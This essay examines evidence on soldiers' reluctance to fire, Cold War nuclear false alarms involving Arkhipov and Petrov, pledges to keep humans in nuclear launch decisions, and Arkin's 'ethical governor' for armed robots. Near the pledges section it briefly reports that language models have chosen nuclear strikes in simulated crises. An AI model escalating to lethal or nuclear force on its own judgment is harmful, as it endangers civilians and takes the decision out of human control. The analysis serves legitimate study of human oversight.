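The most famous evidence that soldiers hold back is Samuel Lyman Atwood Marshall's "ratio of fire", the share of soldiers in contact with the enemy who fired at them. Marshall, a Detroit newspaperman who became a US Army historian, claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that most American infantrymen in the Second World War never fired at the enemy.

Marshall's figures varied. *The Secret of the Soldiers Who Didn't Shoot* (Fredric Smoler, American Heritage, 1989) quotes him telling commanders to expect no more than a quarter of their men to strike a real blow, even if they were well trained and experienced. Elsewhere in the chapter it quotes, Marshall gives an average of 15 per cent over an entire engagement, with one man in four as the best result of the most aggressive companies. Jordan (2002) notes that he credited one airborne battalion with as much as 30 per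 cent.

Marshall also gave several explanations. His moral explanation was that the American soldier absorbs a fear of aggression in childhood, which "stays his trigger finger" without his knowing it. But Marshall also blamed ordinary fear, which paralyzes soldiers, and he compared battle to an office, where a minority does most of the work. People who cite him as proof that humans are reluctant to kill rely on the first explanation and leave out the others.

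He said his evidence came from group interviews. After a night battle on Makin Island in the Pacific in November 1943, he gathered the survivors and questioned them together over four days until their stories agreed. He said he did the same with about 400 rifle companies in Europe. In lectures he put the total at 603, and by 1957 he was putting it at "something over 500".

The historian Spiller (1988), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, checked whether Marshall could have questioned 400 companies. At Marshall's own standard of two to four days per company, this would have taken at least 800 days. On the most generous assumptions he would have finished in October or November 1946, about when he was writing the book. John Westover, the assistant who travelled across Europe with him, couldn't remember him ever asking who had fired. Marshall's surviving notebooks contain no statistics.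 Spiller concluded that the systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention".

*S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire* (Chambers, 2003) reports the recollections of Frank Brennan, a lieutenant who escorted Marshall in Korea in 1953. Brennan saw the general talk to about half a dozen enlisted men in a bunker for an hour or two and take a few cryptic notes. Brennan thought this worked very well for reconstructing a fight. Firing came up only incidentally, and Marshall didn't press the point. Chambers thinks Marshall's famous figure was probably a guess, included because his argument needed a dramatic statistic.

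Evidence from Makin, the one battle that Marshall certainly investigated closely, also contradicts him. The Army's published history of the battle, which other historians edited from his manuscript, describes "trigger-happy" men. In one incident, an engineer who had heard firing but seen no enemy ran along the shore shouting that there were 150 Japanese in the trees. The troops fired at the bushes and kept firing despite shouted orders to stop. Engen found that Marshall admitted in his memoirs that he had left this behaviour out of his reports at the time because he already believed that too little firing was the real problem.

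Veterans were angrier than the historians. Harold Leinbaugh, who had commanded a rifle company in Germany, asked how many six-man patrols would have to go out before one of them contained a man or two willing to shoot. If 15 per cent of soldiers were willing to fire and patrols were chosen at random, nobody would fire in about 38 per cent of six-man patrols (0.85 to the sixth power). An army would surely have noticed that more than a third of its small patrols couldn't defend themselves. But Leinbaugh was wrong to think that a company could easily end up with a whole platoon of non-firers. For a platoon of forty, the chance is below one in 600.

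Marshall has defenders. One reader, in a letter published in American Heritage's *Marshall Continued*, asked why critics singled out the ratio when Marshall had made so many other sharp observations about the Army, from overloaded soldiers to badly dug trenches. Unlike those observations, he presented the ratio as a measurement. If he had measured it, there should be records, and someone who was with him should remember it.

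### What other armies' records contain

Discrediting Marshall doesn't prove that everybody fired. The best other evidence from the same war comes from Canada. During 1944 and 1945, Canadian infantry officers filled in questionnaires about their battles soon after leaving combat, so that the army could improve its training. Engen read over 150 of them, as he reports in *Killing for Their Country*, a 2008 essay that the Canadian Military Journal reposted in 2023. *Against A Noble Lie*, Book and Sword's review of his later book, gives the number as 161. Officers often complained that their men fired too much, which wasted ammunition and gave away their positions, but none complained that they fired too little.

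Meanwhile, British and Canadian weapons specialists were carrying out a study close to the one Marshall claimed to have done. Between June 1944 and May 1945 they visited over 100 rifle companies in north-west Europe and interviewed men from commanding officers to privates about how they used their weapons. They criticised the Sten gun as unreliable and liked the Lee-Enfield rifle, but as far as Engen can tell, they found no sign of widespread failure to fire.

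These sources have weaknesses too. An officer in combat can't see what each of thirty men is doing, and he may not want to report that most of them did nothing. An officer's failure to mention the problem in a questionnaire is weaker evidence than an answer to a direct question about it. Some wartime American reports did complain about infantrymen who didn't shoot. In his 2008 essay, Engen wrote that the documents could disprove Marshall, but by 2011 he allowed that Marshall might have encountered low volumes of fire in some American companies at some times, which seems about right.

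Soldiers also had good reasons not to fire. The terrain might offer nothing to aim at, or a sergeant might have ordered them to hold their fire. Canadian training stressed fire discipline, which meant waiting until the enemy was close enough to hit. A 1944 manual for instructors cited an estimate that each casualty in the previous war had taken 75,000 rounds of small-arms ammunition, and said that accuracy was more important than volume. Samuel Stouffer's team of psychologists, who surveyed American soldiers during the Second World War, found that new men made the mistake of shooting before they could see a target far more often than they froze. A veteran company might fire less than an inexperienced one because it was more skilled.

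Engen points out that even if Marshall's figure were accurate, it couldn't show that most men were unable to kill. Marshall never interviewed the same soldiers again after their next battle, so he couldn't know whether the non-firers were always the same people. If each soldier had a one-in-five chance of firing in every action, whatever he had done before, about 20 per cent would fire each time, but 89 per cent would have fired at least once after ten actions.

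Engen's evidence of excessive firing doesn't show that soldiers wanted to kill. Firing at a hedge can calm a soldier's nerves, and it may also let him avoid shooting at a person. The Canadian records are strong evidence against Marshall's claim that most men didn't fire, but weaker evidence against Grossman's later claim that many of those who did fire weren't really trying to hit anyone.

### Korea, Vietnam and training

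Marshall reported that 55 per cent of soldiers fired their weapons in Korea and over 90 per cent in Vietnam. Armies and popular books have spread a version of events in which the US Army read *Men Against Fire*, changed its training, and so taught its soldiers to kill. Grossman credits the change mostly to conditioning. Recruits stopped shooting at round targets on a quiet range and began shooting at man-shaped ones that popped up without warning and fell when hit, until firing at a human outline became a reflex.

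That may well have made soldiers quicker to shoot, but the numbers aren't reliable enough to show it. The starting figure is probably a guess. Marshall was also the observer in Korea, and by then he wanted to show that his advice had worked. Chambers reports that Jordan accepts the Korean figure but attributes it to smaller squads carrying more automatic weapons. A man with an automatic weapon has more reason to fire, and his comrades rely on him to do it.

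There is independent evidence for Vietnam. In 1987 Russell Glenn surveyed 258 veterans of the 1st Cavalry Division, and he summarised the results in a 2002 article available on HistoryNet. Only nine, about 3.5 per cent, said they had never fired at the enemy. Since men might not want to admit this, Glenn also asked about their comrades. The veterans estimated that in a typical engagement about 84 per cent of men with individual weapons fired, and about 90 per cent of those with crew-served weapons such as machine guns.

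The veterans were recalling events from some twenty years earlier, and those who answer a survey may not be typical. But Glenn asked why the remaining men hadn't fired, which makes his study more useful than Marshall's. Among veterans who explained why a comrade hadn't fired, 80 per cent named fear as a cause. They generally described the fear as temporary. A soldier pinned behind a log would start shooting once artillery distracted the enemy, and a new man who froze in his first firefight would probably fire in the next. Many others didn't fire because they had another job to do, such as treating the wounded or calling in artillery, or because they were at the back of a column and would have hit their friends.

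Moral objections were a small part of why soldiers held back. Glenn's veterans remembered conscientious objectors who served as medics without weapons. One was unusual enough that they remembered him telling his platoon he wouldn't shoot even if the enemy was about to overrun them. The others respected him for it.

Glenn himself warned that results from Vietnam can't show what soldiers did in 1944. They do show that by the late 1960s a partly conscripted army could get most of its men to fire. Marshall's ratio, meanwhile, had gained an influence of its own. Spiller told American Heritage a story about a newly arrived American lieutenant who was caught in an ambush in 1971 with experienced South Vietnamese troops. The troops had taken cover, but the lieutenant jumped up and emptied his magazine. He explained that he had learned in training that only a quarter of soldiers fire, so he had to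 set an example.

### Grossman, Collins, Malešević and the laboratory

Writers who think soldiers hold back disagree about why. Grossman's *On Killing* (1995) claims that most people have an inborn resistance to killing other humans, and that it is so strong that many soldiers would die before overcoming it. Besides Marshall, he cites the 27,574 muskets that the Union army collected after Gettysburg. About nine in ten were loaded, and some 12,000 had more than one charge in the barrel. Grossman suggests that men had kept loading to look busy while avoiding firing. But a frightened man surrounded by the noise of other muskets might easily not notice that his own had failed to fire, and load another charge on top of the first.

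Grossman also relies on studies from the Second World War in which 98 per cent of soldiers became psychiatric casualties after sixty days of continuous combat. The remaining 2 per cent showed signs of an aggressive psychopathic personality, and Grossman infers that men like these did most of the face-to-face killing in history. But the studies measured who broke down, and a man can kill several people before that happens. Grossman's theory also makes exceptions for people who act in groups, under authority, or against an enemy who is running away. Engen says these exceptions are substantial, and they cover a large part of what soldiers do in any war.

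Engen's biological argument against Grossman is less convincing than his historical one, and he admits that he isn't a biologist. He points to chimpanzees studied by Jane Goodall, one band of which exterminated another between 1974 and 1977. This refutes Grossman's claim that animals rarely kill their own kind, but it doesn't show what inhibitions humans have.

His other main example is Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an authority figure told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. About 65 per cent went all the way to a level they believed lethal. Engen argues that a resistance so easy to undo probably doesn't exist. I don't think this follows, because a real resistance can still give way under enough pressure. His own figures suggest that the resistance was real. Under the same orders, having to hold the victim's hand down on the shock plate cut the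 share who went to the end to 30 per cent.

The American sociologist Randall Collins argues that the difficulty lies in confrontation rather than in killing. His book *Violence* (2008) draws on photographs and videos of fights and riots, police evidence, and accounts of combat, including Marshall's, which he treats as roughly right. He finds that most angry confrontations end in bluster. When violence does break out, a small minority, often around a tenth of the people present, does nearly all of it, and does it badly. Collins thinks this is because people automatically match each other's gestures and moods, and attacking someone goes against this tendency. This creates what he calls confrontational tension, which a person feels as fear even if the real danger is small.

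People become violent when something lets them bypass the tension, such as a weak victim, a supportive crowd, or enough distance that they don't have to see the victim's face. The tension can also break suddenly when the enemy collapses, and the attackers may then go on killing long after resistance has ended. Du Picq described ancient battle in much the same way. This also implies that the restraint Collins describes is dangerous, because it can disappear all at once.

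Siniša Malešević, a sociologist in Dublin, doubts that fighters feel any constant tension. In *Why Humans Fight* (2022) he argues that what people feel in close combat depends on their society, their organisation and the small group around them. For an earlier study, he and Niall Ó Dochartaigh interviewed former fighters from two very different forces, the IRA and the Bosnian Serb army, about why they had gone on fighting. Loyalty to close comrades was central in both, but each organisation produced and used it differently. On this view, an army gets men to kill by building a setting in which they will do it for one another, and doesn't have to suppress a natural horror of killing. Some of the men will feel horror, others excitement, and others not much.

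The most direct test of whether people have an inborn aversion to killing comes from a laboratory, although laboratory conditions are very different from combat. Interviews with veterans can't settle the question because the veterans have already been through training and war, and Collins's photographs don't show what the people in them felt.

In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Fiery Cushman and three colleagues asked about a hundred volunteers to carry out pretend attacks on an experimenter, such as firing a fake pistol into his face or hitting a false leg with a hammer. The volunteers all knew that nobody could get hurt. The researchers measured how much small blood vessels narrowed, which is one sign of stress. They narrowed more in people who performed these acts than in people who watched someone else do them or who made equally strenuous movements with no violent meaning.

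Performing a violent act seems to disturb people even when they know it is harmless, which supports Grossman's basic intuition. Nobody in the room was in danger or angry, so the reaction can't have been fear of being hit, and it was probably not Collins's tension either. Concern for a victim doesn't fully explain it, since people who only watched reacted less. But the volunteers still fired the fake pistol when a scientist politely asked them to. The experiment shows discomfort, but it gives no reason to think that discomfort alone would stop a soldier whose friends were under attack.

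### How much was left before the machines came

The evidence suggests that soldiers' moral reluctance to kill is weak, and that fear restrains them more strongly but less steadily. Cushman's and Milgram's experiments give reason to believe that people are averse to hurting others at close quarters. In combat, though, Glenn's veterans named fear far more often than conscience. The trench truces, the best-documented case of soldiers sparing each other on a large scale, depended heavily on the threat of retaliation. I wouldn't put a percentage on any of this, because the one precise, widely quoted figure has almost no evidence behind it.

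Armies found ways to overcome both reluctance to kill and fear long before anyone could automate a soldier. The oldest was probably to have men fight in groups. Du Picq thought that men who knew each other well would stand where braver strangers would run, and Marshall himself said that machine-gun crews fired reliably when single riflemen didn't. Groups can also make men crueller. Engen cites the Israeli psychologist Ben Shalit, who found far more breaches of the military code among support troops than among combat troops. This suggests that men don't need experience of killing to lose their inhibitions.

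Training has probably helped soldiers to fire, although nobody can say by how much. Canadian soldiers in 1944 seem to have needed more practice at holding their fire than at opening fire.

Distance did more than either to reduce reluctance to kill in war. Shells and mortar bombs caused more than half of the British army's wounds in the First World War, and the men who fired them seldom saw whom they hit. Even if Marshall had been completely right about riflemen, their reluctance would have had only a modest effect on total deaths, because riflemen weren't doing most of the killing. Bomber crews also killed from a distance, as drone crews later did, though drone crews see their targets on a screen.

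The limit that machines would remove most completely is therefore the local reluctance to start a fight between two groups of frightened men who have to live opposite each other. Their own commanders were always a threat to it. In 1916, staff officers had to order raids because they couldn't see what was happening in the front trench. Reed watched assaults in Ukraine on a live video feed from a dugout several kilometres back. A general with such a feed would notice within a day or two if his gunners kept shelling the same empty crossroads.

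## Officers who doubted the alarm in the nuclear age (1962–1983 and since)

Unlike a soldier with a rifle, almost nobody in the nuclear forces of the Cold War could see the people they might kill. Officers in bunkers or submarines had to judge whether the enemy had already attacked, so doubt mattered more than reluctance to kill a visible person. Two Soviet officers, Vasily Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, are famous for doubting at the right moment, and people often credit each with saving the world. The evidence for Petrov's doubt is much better than for Arkhipov's, and it is not clear in either case that a nuclear war would otherwise have followed.

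### Arkhipov and submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left their base near Murmansk for Cuba. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one of them with a nuclear warhead about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy, which was soon blockading the island, hunted the submarines without knowing they had nuclear weapons. Valentin Savitsky captained one of the submarines, B-59, and Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, happened to be aboard.

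On 27 October American destroyers dropped practice depth charges around B-59 as a signal to surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of the signal three days earlier, but the captains say they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012). Savitsky therefore had no particular reason to think the explosions were harmless.

Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board, gave the best-known account, translated in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. The temperature was 45 to 50°C, and duty officers were fainting in the bad air. After about four hours of this and one especially heavy explosion, Savitsky, who couldn't reach the General Staff, ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready and shouted that the war might already have started. He then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, controlled his anger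 and decided to surface.

In a 2012 interview summarised by the National Security Archive (2022), Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, placed the critical moment after B-59 had surfaced. American aircraft, he said, flew low over the boat with searchlights on, firing their cannon. Savitsky thought the war had begun and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

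Ketov wasn't on board, and Orlov didn't see what happened on the tower. Arkhipov did, but he spoke about it publicly only once, in a 1997 talk published in English as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. He doesn't mention a nuclear order or any part he played. He says the searchlights blinded the men on the bridge, so the captain physically couldn't give orders, and once the captain could see again, it was clear that the plane was firing past the boat. Arkhipov was angry that a newspaper had exposed the affair, so his silence about the torpedo is weak evidence that no such order was given.

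*U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that the other submarine commanders didn't believe Savitsky ever gave the order. Retellings have also added details to the story. Orlov mentions only a consultation, but a version in Arms Control Wonk (2010) has three officers making a private agreement and voting on whether to fire.

The captains had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked them and holed the hull. The Americans had not holed B-59, so the instructions favoured holding fire. On Ketov's account, Arkhipov looked carefully at what the Americans were doing and kept a panicking captain within his instructions. This took accurate perception and calm more than doubt. A program with the same rule and a working hull sensor would not have met the condition for firing either.

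The historian Martin Sherwin, who was a junior officer in a US anti-submarine squadron at the time, argues in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited* that in every version of the story, the torpedo would have been fired without Arkhipov. This is too strong, because Savitsky might have calmed down by himself, and Ketov, whom Sherwin quotes, gave some of the credit to the delay in diving. The blocked stairway that caused the delay is an example of what Clausewitz called friction, and it may have prevented a disaster. Automating the submarine would remove both this source of delay and the risk of an exhausted captain losing his temper in the heat.

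Fear of death seems to have been a firmer restraint aboard another of the submarines, B-130. Burr and Blanton retell an incident in which its captain, Nikolai Shumkov, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedoes, including the nuclear one, to impress the political officer. He then told his subordinates that he had no intention of using the nuclear one, "because we would go up with it if we did". Someone commanding an uncrewed submarine from shore wouldn't have that reason to hold back.

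### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that monitored the Soviet early-warning satellites. An alarm signaled a missile launch from the United States, then four more. The computer gave the alert its highest reliability rating.

Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reports that the satellite on watch, a missile field in Montana and the sun were in line at that moment. High clouds above the field could have reflected enough infrared light into the satellite's sensors to look like a missile's exhaust.

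Petrov told his superiors within five minutes that the alarm was false. In an interview with The Washington Post, *I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut* (1999), he gave several reasons besides that feeling. His training had taught him that a real attack would be massive, and nobody would start a war with five missiles. He had worked with the system since the 1970s and knew that the authorities had rushed it into service. Soviet ground radars showed nothing.

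The lack of radar confirmation was the weakest of these reasons. Forden and colleagues estimated that satellites gave perhaps 30 minutes' warning and radars no more than 15. Five minutes into a real attack, the radars would also have shown nothing, so the lack of confirmation was hardly evidence of a false alarm. The small number of missiles was a much better reason, although it depended on the Americans attacking as his instructors expected.

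Accounts differ on whether Petrov broke the rules. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) says he breached his instructions, because the protocol based the decision on the computer's readings, and claims that he decided not to report the alarm to his superiors. But it also says he phoned headquarters to report a malfunction, and in 1999 he said that the computer had already alerted the General Staff automatically. He insisted that the alarm was false, and evidently didn't hide it from anyone.

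Clausewitz thought the dread of responsibility held commanders back. In Petrov's bunker the same dread would have favoured reporting an attack, because passing the computer's warning upwards was the safe course for his career. He told the BBC that nobody would have objected. Investigators later pressed him about gaps in his log, and he believed they wanted a scapegoat. He attributed his decision to being the only officer on his team with a civilian education, as the others had learned to give and obey orders. He may have been right, but nobody knows what his colleagues would have done. Fear froze him for only a few seconds, and he reached the right answer by reasoning, helped by a low opinion of his equipment.

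It is less certain that Petrov prevented a war. The BBC thought the Soviet Union would almost certainly have retaliated if he had confirmed the alarm. Pavel Podvig, who co-wrote the article about the sunlight, disagrees on his website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022). He argues that the Soviet Union had built its forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate, and that it would have waited for nuclear explosions on its own soil rather than launch on a warning. At least three command centres stood above Petrov's, and at most they would have issued a preliminary command that prepared the forces for launch.

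Podvig's argument about Soviet plans is persuasive because it draws on how the Soviet Union organised its forces. He has less support for his claim that somebody higher up would certainly have recognised the error. Even a preliminary command might have been dangerous if the Americans had detected the preparations and readied their own missiles.

### How much one alarm proves

Some invented numbers show why Petrov was right to be suspicious. Suppose that on any given night the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000. The warning system detects 95 per cent of attacks, and it gives a false alarm on one quiet night in 1,000. Over ten million nights, we would expect roughly this:

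| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 95 | 5 |
| No attack | 10,000 | 9,989,900 |

Of the 10,095 alarms, 95 are real, or 0.94 per cent. The system detects attacks well, but attacks are so rare that false alarms far outnumber real ones.

Launching missiles after every alarm would start about 105 wars by mistake for each real attack it answered. The chance of at least one false alarm is 31 per cent in the first year and 97 per cent over ten years, while the chance of a real attack in those ten years is under 4 per cent.

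But a machine doesn't have to follow that rule. A program given the rarity of attacks could do the same division and hold fire. It could also use Petrov's argument about the five missiles. If one real attack in a hundred began with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms showed so few, the chance that this alarm was real would fall to about 1 in 5,000.

But the result depends heavily on the numbers people give the program. Podvig writes that the satellites' designers were proud of having computers make the assessment instead of people. If they had been so confident that they set the false-alarm rate at one night in ten million, the program would have rated each alarm 99 per cent certain, with no grounds for discounting it. Petrov knew from experience that the system was unreliable. A program would allow for that only if its designers admitted it, or if it learned from a record of past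 failures, which a new system doesn't have.

The chance of an attack is even harder to set. If a nervous government put it at 1 in 1,000 for that night and left the other figures alone, the probability that an alarm meant a real attack would be 49 per cent. Thirty years later, Petrov thought the odds had been 50-50. A program can therefore stop being cautious just when its owners are most frightened, even if nobody changes its reasoning. Even at 49 per cent, a country whose missiles would survive a first strike should surely wait.

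### When people made the danger

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack because somebody had fed a training exercise into the live warning system. Fighters took off before officers checked the satellites and radars and found no missiles. Podvig mentions that the Soviet Union apparently had a training-tape accident of its own in the 1970s. The next American false alarms, in June 1980, came from a faulty computer chip. People discovered both the human error of 1979 and the chip fault of 1980 by comparing the warnings with other sensors. Software can make such comparisons too, if its designers connect it to the other sensors and the same error doesn't reach all of them.

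Misreading another government's intentions is harder to correct. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that leaders fit new evidence to what they already believe. They tend to see a rival's behaviour as more planned and unified than it is, and to underestimate how threatening their own precautions look to others. Clausewitz expected bad information to cause delay because generals overrate the enemy's strength, but leaders who overrate the enemy's hostility, as Jervis describes, have a reason to strike first.

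In 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, expected a surprise nuclear attack and had ordered Soviet spies to look for signs of one. Spies with those orders were likely to report signs whether or not anyone was preparing an attack. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people on board. In November NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons, and some Soviet commanders appear to have thought it might be cover for a real strike. Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) reports from declassified intelligence that they loaded nuclear bombs onto aircraft.

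Slate credits Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, with preventing an escalation. He saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised against raising the American one in reply. A presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that he had acted on instinct, without knowing how worried the Soviets were. Historians still disagree about how worried they were, and so about how close the exercise came to starting a war. If the board was right, Perroots's restraint owed a good deal to ignorance. A better-informed officer might also have advised restraint, or might have recommended putting bombers on the runway.

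These stories are a biased sample, because if an officer's mistake had started a general nuclear war, few historians would be left to record it. If people responded correctly to serious alarms 99 per cent of the time, the chance of getting twenty in a row right would be 82 per cent. At 90 per cent, it would be 12 per cent. Survivors would find an unbroken record of success in either case, so they couldn't infer from it how reliable people had been. General George Butler, who took over the US Strategic Air Command in 1991, attributed the outcome to "skill, luck and divine intervention", as Russia Matters quotes him, and suspected that the last had contributed most.

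Public memory is also biased in the opposite direction. Podvig notes that false alarms happened all the time, and most are forgotten because officers dealt with them as routine. People remember the few that needed an officer to act heroically, which makes the system look more fragile than it may have been.

The first bias does not affect smaller disasters, because people survive to investigate them. Human judgement has a mixed record in these cases. Doubt did not save the Korean airliner, or the Iranian airliner that the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down in 1988 with 290 people aboard. The cruiser's crew had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, while their ship's computers correctly showed it climbing.

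### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a partly automatic nuclear retaliation system, called Perimeter or the Dead Hand, to ensure that missiles would launch even if an American strike had killed the leadership. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, dates its entry into service to 1985. According to the usual account, the leadership would switch it on in a crisis. Sensors would then monitor for the light, pressure and ground shock of nuclear explosions. If they detected explosions and the system couldn't reach the General Staff, authority would pass to duty officers in a deeply buried bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast launch codes to the surviving missiles.

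The details are uncertain. Beudot describes three officers in the bunker, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, drawing on a *Wired* article, describes one. Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, reports that interviews with former Soviet officials raised the possibility of a fully automatic system, but that some of the officials questioned whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. The journalist David Hoffman, in another book called *The Dead Hand* (2009), writes that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

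They had good reason to, because an accidental explosion and a broken communications link might together resemble a successful first strike, and a person might notice something the sensors weren't built to detect. Still, the officers in the bunker would have known very little beyond what the system showed them. Fear of retaliation could hardly have stopped them, because by then they would have believed their country destroyed. They might have refused out of pity for the people on the other side, or because revenge no longer served any purpose, but nobody knows how likely that was.

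Perimeter may have helped to restrain Soviet leaders. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes the explanation that two Soviet veterans of the programme, Valery Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, gave to Wired. A leader who fears losing his missiles on the ground has a reason to launch at the first warning, whereas one who is sure of retaliation can wait to see whether the alarm is real. Perimeter would thus have given leaders more time to doubt an alarm. West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that Yarynich also thought it stupid to keep the system secret, because a threat deters only an enemy who knows about it. Any calming effect on Soviet leaders didn't depend on publicity, since they already knew about Perimeter. But the evidence for that effect is insiders' recollections, and no one has identified a crisis in which a leader waited because of Perimeter.

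### Pledges of human control

Several nuclear states now promise to keep people involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it would keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar statement that year. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, the US defence act for 2025 made it national policy that AI must not compromise the requirement for positive human action.

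As of 2026, these commitments are still declarations and national policies, and no treaty obliges a nuclear state to keep a person in the launch decision. Russia has made no comparable public pledge. In late 2025, the United States and Russia both voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. An outside inspector would also struggle to check such a pledge, because software that recommends a launch can look much the same as software that orders one.

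No nuclear government proposes to let a language model order a strike, though models have chosen nuclear strikes in simulated crises. Governments are much more likely to use AI in the work that comes before the order, such as detecting launches and summarising the evidence for a leader who has minutes to read it. The American text of 2022 covers that work because it refers to informing the decision, while the Lima statement mentions only the decision to use the weapons. Under the Lima wording, a state could replace everyone in Petrov's bunker with software and still keep its promise, as long as a person further up gave the order.

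## Whether human failings cause atrocities or prevent them (2007–2025)

Fear can keep a soldier behind a wall, but it can also make him fire on a family whose car was slow to stop at a checkpoint. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought that soldiers' fear and anger greatly harmed civilians. From 2007 he argued that armed robots might one day behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers. He called this a hypothesis, and he compared the robots with soldiers as they actually behave, so a robot could sometimes kill the wrong person and still meet his standard.

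Arkin, in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), gave several reasons why robots might commit fewer atrocities than soldiers. The most important is that a robot doesn't have to protect itself. A soldier who can't tell whether a man is carrying a rifle or a shovel has to decide before the man can shoot him. A robot can move closer or wait for the man to fire first, because if it guesses wrong, the army loses only a machine. Robots also don't get angry or want revenge for a dead friend. Arkin thought software would be less likely than people to interpret new information to fit what they already expected. He also hoped that soldiers would behave better next to a robot that could record and report their crimes.

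The self-preservation argument is the strongest of these, but it shows only what an army could allow its robots to do. An army with only four expensive robots might well set them to shoot early to avoid losing them.

### What troops in Iraq told the Army

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers came from the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team. In 2006 the team gave an anonymous questionnaire to 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq, asking for the first time about ethics as well as morale and stress.

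| | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 55% | 40% |
| Would report a comrade for damaging property unnecessarily | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced an ethical situation and not known how to respond | 28% | 31% |

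Well over a third of the troops surveyed thought torture acceptable in some circumstances, such as to save a comrade's life. About one in ten said they had hit or kicked a noncombatant, or damaged Iraqi property, when they didn't need to. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as troops with low levels.

These are bad figures for an army that had trained its people in the laws of war, and they support Arkin's claim that there was plenty of room for improvement. They are weaker evidence about killing. The one-in-ten figure counts a broken door the same as a beaten prisoner, and some respondents probably hid what they had done. Combat may also explain part of the link with anger, because a soldier who has been in more fights has more reason to be angry and more chances to mistreat people. The biggest gap is that the team didn't ask about mercy, so its figures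 don't show how often a soldier could have shot somebody and chose not to.

### How the ethical governor would check a shot

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype of the software that would keep such a robot within the law. The governor sits between the robot's planning software and its weapon.

1. The planning software identifies a target and proposes an attack.
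2. The governor compares the situation with a list of constraints, which programmers have taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the attack would break a single prohibition, the robot holds its fire.
3. Even if nothing prohibits the attack, at least one instruction for the mission must require it. Where the rules are silent, the robot doesn't shoot.
4. The governor estimates the harm to civilians and tries other weapons and firing positions to reduce it. If every option exceeds the limit for a target of that importance, the robot holds its fire.
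5. When the governor blocks an attack, it tells the planning software to look for another way. It also tells the operator which constraint was at stake, as Arkin and colleagues specify.

The robot may fire only if the shot would break no prohibitions, at least one instruction requires it, and the expected harm to civilians does not exceed the set limit.

Arkin's robot design left out anger but, as a further safeguard, included a crude substitute for remorse. This was a number representing guilt, which would rise whenever an attack did more damage than the robot had predicted. Once the number passed a certain level, the robot would stop using the weapon. MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots*, a blog post about Arkin's first report, quotes a summary that mentions these "affective functions".

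The governor's weakness is that it depends on the sensors and the planning software. If they label a shepherd as an insurgent, the governor won't apply the rule against shooting civilians. Schneier on Security's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008) quotes Arkin himself describing this early work as "very preliminary".

### The case for keeping mercy

Arkin's critics accept that robots won't feel anger, but ask which other emotions robots will lack. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller collected most of these critics' arguments in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) to refute them.

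*Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) makes the best-known argument that soldiers' emotions protect civilians. It imagines a frightened mother running towards her children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. It argues that telling a fighter from a civilian can require judging intentions, that this requires understanding emotions, and that only a being with emotions can understand them. A robot would therefore kill people a soldier would have spared. The last premise is doubtful, because a program might learn to recognise a frightened face without ever being frightened, just as a doctor can diagnose a pain she has never had. But Human Rights Watch also argued that even a robot that identified everyone correctly would be unable to show mercy.

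Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, conceded more to Arkin in his 2013 report. He agreed that robots wouldn't act out of revenge, panic or spite, and wouldn't torture anyone unless programmed to. He thought that if robots could follow the law better than people, armies might have a duty to use them. But he believed a decision to kill may call for compassion and intuition, which people "at least might possess" and robots do not.

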